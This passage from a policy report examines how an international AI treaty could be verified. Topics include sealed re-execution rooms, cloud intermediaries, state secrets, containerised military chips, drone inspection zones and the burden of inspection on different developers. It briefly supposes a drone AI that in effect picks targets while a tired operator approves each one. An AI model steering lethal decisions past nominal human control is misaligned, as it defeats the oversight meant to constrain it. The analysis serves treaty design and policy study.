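4. The verifier picks some hashes. The owner feeds the matching data into a sealed environment inside the data centre, which contains three small clusters. The owner trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last.
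5. Each cluster re-runs the job and checks it against the treaty. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

Customers' data would never leave the building, whereas in the tap design by Cankaya and colleagues it would leave in encrypted form. However, this requires more sealed rooms, and each one is another place where information could leak.

Random sampling would also protect most customers, because the verifier would examine very few requests. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checks 11,000 of those requests, or one in 1.6 million, and finds no violation, it can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules.

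Step 3 may worry customers more than the sampling does. The owner has to be able to produce the content of any job the verifier picks, but may have promised its customers to delete that content or never to look at it. A store of everyone's traffic would also attract thieves and legal demands for the data. Some customers use Confidential Computing to hide their work from the cloud company, which Baker and colleagues describe as the feature's more common use. These customers would have to supply the data themselves or give up some of that protection.

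The design exists mainly on paper, and nobody has yet built the hard-wired device that would remove hidden signals from the traffic. Cankaya thinks that owners and governments will accept the design only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a data centre with $3 billion of chips, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. Training is also harder to monitor than answering questions, because the chips exchange far more data and the isolated group might have to include the whole cluster.

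A reader of the draft objected that re-execution requires every part of the software to give exactly the same result each time. The reader argued that forcing customers to work this way would drive both honest and forbidden work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that software for running finished models usually does this already. The reader accepted this but still saw training as a problem, and added that frequent false alarms could teach verifiers to ignore real violations. The objection seems strongest for cloud companies, whose customers bring their own software and change it whenever they like.

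### What the test racks have shown

Of the two small test projects already under way, Amodo's pilot is closer to Cankaya's design because it also combines taps with re-execution. Lucid Computing describes a different approach in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute where they also run real jobs.

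Lucid's equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how they are used and which model they have loaded. It compares a signed list of jobs with readings of power and network activity, and it never copies or keeps the full traffic. This is better for customers than storing everything they send, but a verifier who became suspicious later could not examine what a job contained.

Lucid will not see in advance how the institute plans to attack the equipment. One goal of the project is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. That would be useful progress, but far from enough for a large data centre. An error of 10 per cent in one direction across the 100,000 chips in the example would amount to 21.6 million chip-hours, three times what a forbidden run needs.

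Lucid Computing itself says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it up. It also reports Amodo's view of the wider field, which is that re-execution algorithms have made significant progress, but work to secure the machines that would run them, install taps and provide physical security is not on track. At the time of Amodo's assessment, nobody had started testing a re-execution system by attacking it.

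Lucid Computing also offers researchers free space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, one cabinet is in place, but AI chips are not guaranteed. Researchers can use the cabinet to study cables, power and access controls. Tests on that cabinet or a 16-chip research cluster cannot show whether a commercial cloud could protect the secrets of thousands of customers during an inspection.

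### Cloud companies as intermediaries

A verifier could avoid dealing with most customers if the cloud company checked them on its behalf. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 for using cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. According to Baker and colleagues, that work used "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much computing a particular customer uses on a particular cluster. A cloud company is well placed to do this because it knows who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long. Baker and colleagues also expect it to notice a violation sooner than an international verifier would.

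A new American rule already requires some of this knowledge. In November 2026 BIS, the US agency that controls exports, announced restrictions intended to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule took effect on 19 November.

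To comply with the American rule, an owner has to find out who ultimately controls its large customers. A treaty on training would also require the owner to know what those customers are doing with the chips. The treaty would have to work for both sides, whereas the American rule protects one country's technology.

The rule could make owners less willing to cooperate with a treaty. If a Malaysian data centre showed its customer list to American inspectors, the inspectors might discover an unlicensed customer with a Chinese parent company. The owner could then face penalties under US export law even though it had complied with the treaty. But Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how exported chips are used could replace bans on whole countries. Owners in Malaysia or Singapore might accept a good deal of inspection in return for easier access to chips.

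Cloud companies could also keep most customers' names private by reporting only the large ones. Suppose they report anyone who uses more than 1 million chip-hours in 90 days, the equivalent of about 460 chips running day and night. A forbidden run of 6.9 million chip-hours would exceed that threshold, unless the developer divided it among seven customers. If it used seven different cloud companies, none of them would see anything to report. To catch this, someone would have to combine all the companies' records, including those of small customers, so the companies would have to share those customers' names.

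Keeping customers' trust is a harder problem. A bill shows how long a customer used the chips but not what for. To vouch for a job's purpose, the cloud company would have to inspect the job or rely on the customer's word. Relying on the customer's word would make the company's assurance little more reliable than the customer's own, but inspecting jobs may lead customers with sensitive work to move to providers outside the treaty or buy their own chips.

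The cloud company may also compete with its customers. If a laboratory rents 50,000 chips from Google to train its next model, Google already knows the size and length of the run, so it would learn nothing new by reporting them to a verifier. But if Google also had to examine the laboratory's code, it would learn about a rival to Gemini. Cankaya's sealed room does not fully solve this, because it is designed to keep secrets from the verifier, and the data-centre owner feeds in the data. An outside body could handle customers' data instead, though it would need access to Google's building.

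Google would also be vouching for its own training runs, which a verifier could hardly accept. A cloud company has reasons to misreport other developers' runs too. It might overlook what its largest customers do because it earns money from them, or it might cast suspicion on a competitor. A verifier would at least have to check the cloud company's own work directly and re-run a random sample of its customers' jobs.

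If cloud companies acted as intermediaries, developers that rent chips would be less exposed than those that own them. Suppose two laboratories use 10,000 chips each. The one that owns its chips has to receive the inspectors, show them its layout and explain why half the chips stood idle for a week after a failed run. For the laboratory that rents, the cloud company deals with the inspectors, and the failed run appears only as a gap in its bill. This advantage mostly disappears if the verifier demands re-execution, because both laboratories then have to produce their code and data. The cloud company would probably recover its costs by raising prices, so other customers, such as the bank and the weather service, would help pay for checks on models they had no part in training.

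## State-backed developers: secrets the law forbids them to show

In the United States and China, it is a crime to show state secrets to a foreign inspector without the government's permission. An engineer who runs a classified model for an intelligence agency therefore can't agree to an inspection just because the safeguards are good enough, as a bank could with its trading code. The engineer's employer may be unable to prove that it has followed a treaty even if it has kept every rule.

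Many state-backed developers have no secrets that the law forbids them to show. People use "state-backed" for at least four different links to a government, and whether a developer has such secrets depends less on ownership than on military work and secrecy law.

### Four links to a state

A state can own a developer, for instance through a sovereign wealth fund. It can fund a developer that it does not own. Its armed forces or intelligence agencies can use the developer's models. Finally, its secrecy laws can bind a private company that handles protected information, whoever the shareholders are. Real developers combine these links in different ways:

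| Developer | Owner | Funding | Military or intelligence use | Private firm under secrecy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of Apertus, Switzerland | Public universities and their computing centre | Public | None known | Not a private firm |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon models), Abu Dhabi | Government | Public | Other parts of the institute do defence-related research | Not a private firm |
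| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Mainly the sovereign wealth fund | Mostly public | Little is public | Not a private firm |
| Z.AI, China | Private and state investors | Mixed | The US government alleges it | Yes |
| DeepSeek, China | Mainly private | Began with a hedge fund's money | US officials allege it | Yes |
| Anthropic, United States | Mainly private investors | Mostly private | Has supplied models for classified work | Yes, for that work |

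Public ownership and public money give a developer few secrets for an inspector to find. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus publish its weights, data and code. Abu Dhabi's government owns the institute that makes Falcon, but anyone can download the weights. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, but neither investment brings military secrets into the company.

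Military and intelligence work can give a developer secrets that the law forbids it to show inspectors. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. In 2025 Anthropic also introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. If a Chinese inspector asked how Anthropic had tested a model for nuclear risks, part of the answer would be in files that the company may not show. The same inspector could check the size of an ordinary training run without seeing those files.

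A Chinese company may not know which of its records are legally secret. China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. The Data Security Law restricts what companies may send abroad, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) notes that this includes transfers to Hong Kong. A manager who is unsure whether a training log counts as a secret will probably refuse to show it, because the penalty for showing too much is worse than for showing too little.

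A private company's work can also gain military value without the company seeking a contract. Asia Society describes teams under China's Central Military Commission that watch cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. Once the military depends on a method, the government has a reason to keep inspectors away from it.

In the formula for exposure, military use raises V, the value of the secret. Secrecy law raises L, the expected legal consequences, because an employee can go to prison for cooperating. A company can decide whether the benefits of a treaty are worth the risk of leaking its own training recipe, but secrecy law takes that decision away from the developer when the secret belongs to the state.

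### Sites, uses, gaps and suppliers

The address of a data centre is barely a secret for most companies, but for an army that depends on its chips, a complete list of addresses is a list of targets. *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that the list would be useful even in peacetime to someone planning a cyber attack. During the Cold War, the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were but not where their submarines were on patrol, and military AI chips might be more like the submarines.

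What the armed forces use a model for, and when, is also sensitive. An inspector who learned that a model plans supply routes would know what to disrupt. An inspector might even be able to anticipate an operation from power readings, if the chips at a military site suddenly became much busier in the days before it.

A state may also want to hide what its models cannot do, since an honest test would reveal whether it had exaggerated their abilities. The United States already keeps some of its measurements secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, so that security agencies can test how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. Asia Society explains that the benchmark is classified because a public threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations. A treaty that required controls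 on models above a certain hacking ability would need both countries to agree on a threshold, but the United States keeps its own secret.

Chip sources matter most where politics could cut off the supply. A chip count at a private Chinese developer could expose smuggled hardware. At a military laboratory, it could also show how far the armed forces depend on foreign suppliers and which supplier a rival should pressure. In 2025, China reportedly told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, so foreign chips in one would also be embarrassing at home.

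The Gulf developers have less to fear from American inspectors on this point. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42 each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The US government therefore already knows where those chips came from (k is close to 1). Although Humain is mainly state-owned and DeepSeek is not, DeepSeek has far more reason to worry about American inspectors checking its chips' serial numbers.

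### Hiding the site while showing the chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a way to check military chips without learning where they are:

1. Both sides bring the hardware to a shared facility, inspect it and install it in an ordinary shipping container.
2. They seal the container and fit sensors that would detect tampering.
3. The owner moves the container wherever it likes. Shipping containers are so common that this one would be hard to pick out.
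4. The hardware inside keeps sending evidence of what it is doing. The signals travel through the owner's network, which disguises where they come from. If they stop for longer than an agreed time, the owner has to bring the container back for inspection.

The sensors could reveal the container's location. A verifier could set off a small underground explosion and record when the container's motion sensor detected it. Seismic waves travel through rock at roughly 6 kilometres per second, so a reading accurate to a tenth of a second would give the distance to within about 600 metres, and a few explosions in different places would locate the container. If the sensor reported times only to the nearest minute, the error could be as much as 180 kilometres. Shielding the sensor would also help, but it might then miss some kinds of tampering.

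Repairs are also difficult, because nobody may open the container to replace a broken chip. If 1 per cent of the working chips failed each month, about 11 per cent would be broken after a year. The owner would have to install spare chips or keep returning to the shared facility.

The two sides might also agree to train models only in large data centres at known addresses and to use the containers only to run finished models. Each side could then monitor the training that might shift the balance of power, while both sides' working military models would probably survive a surprise attack. A state that left the agreement would put its training sites at risk, which gives it a reason to stay. *Verification for International AI Governance* acknowledges that all of this is highly speculative.

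Its other, much simpler recommendation is that states keep AI data centres away from weapons and other sensitive sites. Inspectors visit a data centre mainly to see its racks, cables and layout, but if it is on a military base, they also see the base. Moving a data centre later would be expensive, so the advice is most useful before construction begins.

In July 2025, the US Energy Department selected four of its own sites for AI data centres. One is Savannah River in South Carolina, which supplies tritium for American nuclear weapons. The department had practical reasons, such as available land and power, but a Chinese inspector counting chips there would have to enter a nuclear weapons site.

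### AI inside weapons

Containers and distance do nothing for a drone that carries its own AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates the prospects of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. It considers four kinds of evidence that a state could offer:

| What the state would show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
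| The AI cannot reach certain functions, such as firing | Inspectors would see the weapon's design, and an AI elsewhere could send the command by radio |
| The device has too little computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy | Inspectors would see the weapon's design |
| The device carries an approved model | The hardware to prove this does not exist, and a software update could replace the model the next day |
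| Past missions followed the rules, according to the device's logs | The logs describe real operations |

Inspecting a weapon does damage because almost any detail can help an enemy build a countermeasure. Checking logs requires the least new technology, and the state could wait until years after a conflict to open them. Until then, it could hand over hashes of the logs, which would make later changes detectable. But a verifier that learns about a violation years later can do little to stop it, and the armed forces may not want to reveal even an old operation.

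Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tries to reduce how much an inspector has to see. It starts from the fact that a drone has many subsystems, such as navigation, communications and firing. If a treaty requires that a human decide to fire, most of these subsystems are irrelevant to the inspection.

Mittelsteadt divides the drone into two kinds of zone. The subsystems that AI must not control go into verification zones, where inspectors may read the code and examine the hardware. Everything else, including the operating system, can stay in quarantine zones that remain closed. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI and trace every instruction that can reach the verification zone. The drone passes if the command to fire can come only from a source that inspectors can see and that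 leads back to a human operator, and not from a quarantine zone.

On an iPhone, for example, Siri uses AI, but the flashlight does not have to. To check that no AI can turn on the flashlight, an inspector needs the flashlight's code and a list of everything that can send it instructions. Apple would be much more willing to show these than the code for the whole operating system.

This partly solves the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified, that inspectors of one weapon learn about code many other systems share, because the shared code can stay in quarantine. But the state still has to reveal how the weapon fires, and later software changes could invalidate the result. Mittelsteadt suggests hashing the approved code so inspectors can recognise changes, or monitoring the faint radiation that electronics emit as they run. He accepts that a determined state could still deceive inspectors, and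 aims to catch a serious violation early enough to respond.

Even a perfect inspection would show only where the command to fire came from. Suppose an AI in the quarantine zone recommends a target every ten seconds and a tired operator approves each one. The drone complies because the command passes through a human, but the AI has in effect chosen the targets.

Applying the same idea to data centres by letting military work stay in a closed zone might work for a rule about a particular function. It fails for a limit on total computing, because closing off even a tenth of a large data centre could leave enough unexplained chip-hours to hide a forbidden run.

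### Whether protection for armies also protects companies

*Verification for International AI Governance* argues that methods good enough for armies would usually protect companies too. If so, engineers can design for military requirements and everyone else will benefit. Some of the methods the paper proposes support this argument better than others.

A sealed machine that releases only a verdict protects a training recipe as well as a war plan. Less strict arrangements also have a commercial precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. Delaying access may suit companies even better than armies, because a model's weights lose much of their commercial value within a year, while a weapon's design can stay sensitive for decades. The verifier would object to the delay in either case.

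The shipping container is a poor fit for companies, because it mainly protects chips from bombing, which is not a problem companies have. An army may accept that a tenth of its chips will be dead by the end of the year if the rest are hard to bomb. The container would also keep a company's secrets, but a company that sells access to its models at a thin margin would lose to any competitor that could repair its machines.

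Any developer's secrets are harder to protect when a person has to judge the evidence. If an automated check gives an ambiguous result, the two sides might let a person look at the evidence and report a single yes or no, but that person's memory cannot be wiped afterwards as a computer's can. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore considers banning such assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years or, in extreme cases, keeping them in an isolated facility. The ban would be a particular problem for commercial secrets, because AI companies want to hire the people who understand a training recipe well enough to judge it.

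The argument is weakest inside a country, because these designs mostly treat a state and its companies as one prover. If the Chinese government runs China's side of a sealed room, the room may protect DeepSeek's data from Washington while giving Beijing a better view of them. Beijing also owns China Telecom, which trains language models too. *Verification for International AI Governance* offers a partial answer for domestic rules. Industry and civil society groups could inspect the regulator's facility, letting the regulator prove that it cannot copy anything. Companies would need similar rights in a treaty facility. With those rights, protection designed for armies would probably cover most commercial secrets, though companies might still not be able to afford it.

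### When the state inspects itself

States could avoid showing secrets to foreigners by doing the inspections themselves. Under this approach, which *Verification for International AI Governance* calls indirect verification, a national regulator examines the developer and the other side examines only the regulator's work. The paper predicts that inspected states will prefer this because it keeps their most valuable secrets from the other side, and that verifiers will dislike it because the evidence is less reliable.

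The loss of reliability depends on whose interests a violation would serve. A government may be glad to catch a private laboratory that secretly exceeds a training limit to beat its competitors. But if the laboratory exceeds the limit because the army asked it to, the regulator and the violator answer to the same leaders. Ownership matters because a state that owns a developer also profits from the violation.

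Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer is cheating, and that honest developers always pass inspection. If an independent inspector would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time, a pass should lower the verifier's estimate to about 2 per cent. A regulator that protects its own government might report a cheat only 10 per cent of the time, in which case a pass should lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent.

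Neither country currently has a regulator that could do the job, even with the best intentions. Asia Society finds that in both countries the bodies that know how to test models have little authority, which lies instead with bodies that have little experience of testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most expertise in the American government, but it cannot block a release and depends on voluntary agreements. The National Security Agency has much more power, but it attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it might want to use the hacking abilities it would be judging.

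In China, several ministries share responsibility for AI, and none specialises in the risks of the most advanced models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes treat as CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutions. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner.

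Political leaders can also overrule the experts. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. Both decisions may have had ordinary reasons, but a Chinese official relying on CAISI's word about an American model would notice that the White House can replace the centre's director and stop its reports. An American official would have at least as much reason to doubt a Chinese regulator.

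Some international systems use foreign experts to review national regulators. In the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, experts from member countries evaluate other members' systems. They can find out whether a regulator has the staff, powers and procedures it claims to have, but not whether it ignored a violation in a particular case. That requires opening the regulator's files, and the United States and China have already fought over files of this kind.

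### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

A company that sells shares in the United States must have an accounting firm audit its books. Since 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected these firms, reading their working papers to check their audits. The board works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

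China's securities regulator restricted foreign access to audit documents in 2009, citing national security. Chinese and American regulators signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the pilot stalled because the American board thought it was seeing too little.

Then, in 2020, Congress passed a law that would bar a company's shares from trading in the United States if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. PCAOB chair Erica Williams summed up the law's message by calling access to American capital markets "a privilege, not a right". About 200 Chinese companies, worth around $1.3 trillion, were at risk, and the first could have been barred in 2024.

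On 12 August 2022, with the dispute unresolved, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China Daily's *Several SOEs plan to delist from NY bourse* lists them as the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, Sinopec's Shanghai petrochemical subsidiary, China Life Insurance and the Aluminum Corporation of China. On 26 August, the American board and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement.

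According to PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the board obtained the right to choose which audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers, keep information as needed, and interview everyone involved in an audit. Inspectors could view sensitive material without redactions, but under "view only" procedures.

China's regulator gave a rather different account, according to a comparison by the Congressional Research Service. It stressed that its own officials would obtain and hand over the documents and take part in the interviews. It also said that the inspectors would work from Hong Kong and that the two sides would have to agree on how to handle certain sensitive data. Neither government published the text, reportedly at China's request. The board selected no companies managed by the central government in its first batch.

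The inspections nevertheless went ahead. In a statement carried by the legal publisher CCH, the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that China had kept its side of the agreement in 2022 by letting inspectors choose the audits, read unredacted papers and question staff. China had objected on secrecy grounds for more than a decade, but it allowed the inspections less than two years after Congress threatened Chinese companies' access to American investors. This suggests that some national-security objections to AI inspections may also be negotiable, if the consequences of refusing are serious enough and the procedure limits what inspectors can take away.

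The five departures suggest the opposite, but the reasons for them are disputed. The Trusted Professional's *Five Chinese State-Owned Businesses Plan to Delist from U.S. Exchanges*, from an association of New York accountants, says the companies left because they did not want to comply with the inspections. The South China Morning Post's *China Life Insurance, PetroChina and Sinopec to delist from NYSE* says the companies themselves cited low trading volumes, high costs and regulatory issues.

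Both explanations could be true. If few people traded the shares, the companies had little to gain from staying, and even a small risk to their secrets would have been enough to make them leave. They also gave up little by leaving. Reuters' *Several Chinese state-owned companies to delist from NYSE* (2022) reported that four of them would keep their listings in Hong Kong and mainland China. The law firm Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) points out that the American authorities had already identified all five as companies that could face a trading ban. The timing makes it plausible that Beijing removed some sensitive cases before it opened the files, but no public evidence proves it.

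The success of 2022 would be harder to repeat with AI inspections than with audits. The United States could threaten to shut Chinese companies out of its stock market because they wanted to be listed there. Under an AI treaty, the two countries would be inspecting each other, and neither would have such a simple penalty. "View only" rules would also protect AI secrets less well. An inspector who reads a page of an oil company's accounts will forget most of the figures, but an AI researcher who reads the key step of a training recipe can remember it, because it fits in one sentence.

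The American board also inspects accounting firms, which are private businesses with reputations to protect, whereas the files inspected under an AI treaty might belong to a government department. PetroChina could leave New York and still sell shares in Hong Kong, but a developer covered by a national treaty could not avoid inspection by changing exchanges. Its government would have to let the inspectors in, break the treaty or negotiate an exemption.

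## Does one rule for all burden some developers more?

A treaty that applies one rule to every developer may still cost some of them far more than others. Whether that is unequal treatment depends on what the treaty was supposed to keep equal. "Uniform" can refer to any of four things:

- Wording: one text applies to everyone, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Procedure: inspectors do the same things at every developer, such as re-running ten stretches of its work.
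- Assurance: the verifier ends up equally confident about every developer, whatever the inspectors had to do to get there.
- Burden: every developer loses the same amount by being checked, in dollars or in proportion to its size.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the same limits on training for all its members. It does not specify how much each developer would lose by proving compliance.

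If inspectors follow the same procedure at every developer, they get less assurance about large developers than small ones, and equal assurance would burden the large ones with more inspection. A hidden run of 6.9 million chip-hours, about what it takes to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, would use 32 per cent of the chip-hours available over 90 days to a developer with 10,000 chips, but only 3.2 per cent of those available to one with 100,000. If inspectors re-run ten randomly chosen stretches at each developer, and a re-run always exposes a false entry, they have a 98 per cent chance of catching the small developer and a 28 per cent chance of catching the large one. They would need about 120 re-runs at the large developer to have a 98 per cent chance there too.

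Suppose every re-run costs the same and the large developer has ten times as many chips as the small one. If both must undergo the same number of re-runs, the small developer pays ten times as much per chip. If the rule instead requires the same level of assurance for both, they pay roughly the same per chip, but the large developer undergoes more re-runs. Each re-run brings more of a developer's code and data into the verifier's machines, so the large developer would run a greater risk of a leak.

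### The argument that uniform rules are unfair

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers that obey the same rule have different verification exposure.
2. The inspection procedure does not adjust to that difference.
3. The developers with more exposure have done nothing to deserve it.

If all three are true, the rule burdens some developers unfairly.

Developers certainly differ in what verification could expose. An inspector could leak a closed laboratory's weights, but not those of a model that anyone can download. How much the amount of exposure differs is far less certain, because nobody has measured it for a real company and the ranking of developers can change with the unit of measurement.

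Only some rules apply the same procedure to everyone. Nuclear inspections vary considerably between sites. DTIRP Treaty Information Center's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a guide from an American defence agency, explains that each inspected plant in the United States negotiates its own arrangement with the IAEA, based mainly on the plant's type and size. The American agreement also lets the government keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises, where inspectors can examine but not copy them. An AI treaty could make similar allowances. They would reduce the difference in exposure but not remove it, because a closed laboratory would still have to put its weights on a machine that the verifier trusts.

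The hardest premise to judge is whether any developer deserves a heavier burden. One objection is that a heavier burden may match a greater risk. The developer with the most capable models could do the most damage by cheating, so inspectors should visit it more often, as a fire inspector visits a fireworks factory more often than a bakery. The most capable models tend to be closed. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models in 2026 at 8 points on its index of ability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

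This objection justifies more inspections, but not everything a developer loses in them. If one company keeps its model closed and another publishes an equally capable one, the published model is probably the greater risk for misuse, because its developer cannot withdraw it. Yet the closed company has more to lose from a leak. The burden therefore depends on how a company earns its money as well as on how dangerous its model is.

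Governments have good reasons to want the weights of dangerous models kept secret, so it would be odd to object that closed laboratories chose secrecy and should accept the losses that follow. The objection doesn't apply at all to a hospital whose records happen to be in an inspected data centre.

### A numerical comparison

In an invented example, treaty inspectors visit a closed laboratory and an open-weight firm every year. Each developer pays $20 million for access, but the laboratory's expected losses from leaks are higher because its secrets are more valuable.

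| | Closed laboratory | Open-weight firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $60 billion | $200 million |
| Cost of access | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected leak losses | $140 million | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$160 million** | **$25 million** |
| **Share of revenue** | **0.27%** | **12.5%** |
| Total if leak losses fall tenfold | $34 million | $20.5 million |
| Share of revenue if leak losses fall tenfold | 0.057% | 10.25% |

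The laboratory's revenue is realistic, since *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. The other figures are illustrative.

The closed laboratory loses more than six times as much money as the open-weight firm, but the share of revenue that the open-weight firm loses is 47 times the laboratory's. The dollar figure is the better measure of how much value the inspections put at risk and how much a company would spend lobbying against them. Whether a company can survive the inspections depends more on the share of revenue it loses. A firm that loses an eighth of its revenue every year might have to close or sell itself to a larger competitor.

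Better protection for secrets would help the laboratory more than the open-weight firm. If new methods cut expected leak losses tenfold, the laboratory's total would fall by 79 per cent and the open-weight firm's by 18 per cent. As a share of revenue, the open-weight firm's total would rise from 47 times the laboratory's to about 180 times. Most technical research on verification tries to reduce leaks, which is what closed laboratories need most. A small open-weight firm would gain more from cheaper inspections.

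The reversal depends much more on the assumption that access costs the same for both developers than on the leak estimate. The laboratory's expected leak losses would have to be almost $7.5 billion a year for it to lose the same share of revenue as the open-weight firm. But the assumption of equal access costs would be false if the price rose with the number of chips. The example also leaves out disruption to operations and legal consequences. For a Chinese open-weight firm with restricted American chips, the legal consequences alone could exceed everything in the table.

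### Why military secrets do not fit into the sum

In principle, a company can estimate how much money it would lose if its secrets leaked. A government that wanted its laboratories to accept inspections could promise to cover those losses, and each laboratory could compare that promise with its own estimate.

Nobody can do the same for a secret about how an army uses AI. Its value depends on whether there is a war, who the enemy is and whether the secret would change the outcome. If a leak had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a war that cost $10 trillion, the expected loss would be $100 million; at one in 1,000, it would be $10 billion. An official could not tell from the available evidence which figure is closer to the truth, and money could not compensate the people who died.

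States also differ from companies in that nobody can force them to sign a treaty, whereas a government can overrule a laboratory that objects to one. A state can therefore refuse a check that would reveal a military secret it is determined to keep, however large the benefits elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines.

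Governments sometimes accept a check they had vetoed once it is narrow enough, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their missile factories under the INF Treaty. When comparing developers, it is therefore better to ask which checks a state would refuse than to invent a dollar figure for its secrets.

### Who loses most from each check

The ranking also depends on what the treaty requires developers to prove. The table below assumes that every developer complies, the inspectors work for a rival government, and the state-linked developer does some military work. For the third claim, it also assumes that the rule covers only models on sale.

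| Claim | Closed developer | Open-weight developer | Hyperscaler | State-linked developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Joint lightest if it rents chips, because the owner receives the inspectors | Joint lightest if it rents chips, for the same reason | Reveals its capacity and layout | **Heaviest:** a list of military sites is a list of targets |
| Training size | **Heaviest:** re-execution needs its code, recipe and saved states | **Lightest** if its data, code and saved states are public; otherwise its recipe is at risk | Has to explain customers' chip-hours | Depends on whether the training is classified |
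| Tested model is the deployed model | **Heaviest:** secret weights must enter a sealed machine | **Lightest:** anyone can test the published file | Has to open its servers, though most weights belong to customers | Little at stake, unless the product shares secrets with a military model |
| Deployment | Its customers' conversations | **Lightest:** most users run copies on other machines | Traffic from all its customers | **Heaviest:** shows what the armed forces use AI for, and when |

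These are judgements based on what each method touches, and a less intrusive method, such as power meters instead of re-execution, can change them.

The hyperscaler never has the heaviest exposure in the table because the table leaves out its customers' losses. If those were included, its data centre might be where verifying deployment causes the greatest losses. The open-weight developer has light exposure in the deployment row, but it might still be unable to obey some rules on deployment.

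A negotiator who chooses which claim to verify also chooses which developers will lose most, even if the rule is worded the same for everyone.

### Nuclear inspections and the fear of unfair competition

States have argued about uneven inspection burdens before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, requires countries without nuclear weapons, but not those that already had them, to accept IAEA inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities. The rationale was that the treaty mainly aimed to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons.

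It still alarmed countries with large civilian nuclear industries. In 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed the one-sided requirement. According to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, they feared that inspectors would interfere with the running of their plants and learn their trade secrets, while American and British competitors had neither problem. They also complained that only they would have to pay for the inspections.

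On 2 December 1967, President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those "with direct national security significance". Two days later, the British minister Fred Mulley made a similar offer in Parliament (Hansard, 1967). When a member asked whether France would follow, Mulley said he thought it unlikely. The Bureau credits the two offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries.

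Carrying out the offers in full would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear countries put together. Australia suggested concentrating on plants with an advanced design or particular importance for international competition. Freedom from inspection would have given American and British firms the greatest advantage at these plants, so a limited number of inspections could do a lot to answer the complaint.

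The American agreement required the IAEA to use the same procedures as in similar plants elsewhere and to avoid discriminating between American firms in similar positions. From 1981 to 1988, the IAEA selected a different fuel factory and two different power reactors about every two years. Between 1983 and 1985, it also inspected a centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, where inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls unannounced.

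The burden remained far from equal. More than 200 American facilities were eligible in 1980, and the IAEA began with three. From 1990 to 1993 it selected none because it was short of money. Later, according to the DTIRP guide, over 250 were eligible and four were under inspection. The nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs explains in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) that the IAEA learns little from inspecting one more civilian plant in a country that already has nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear powers eventually made offers too, but with more restrictions.

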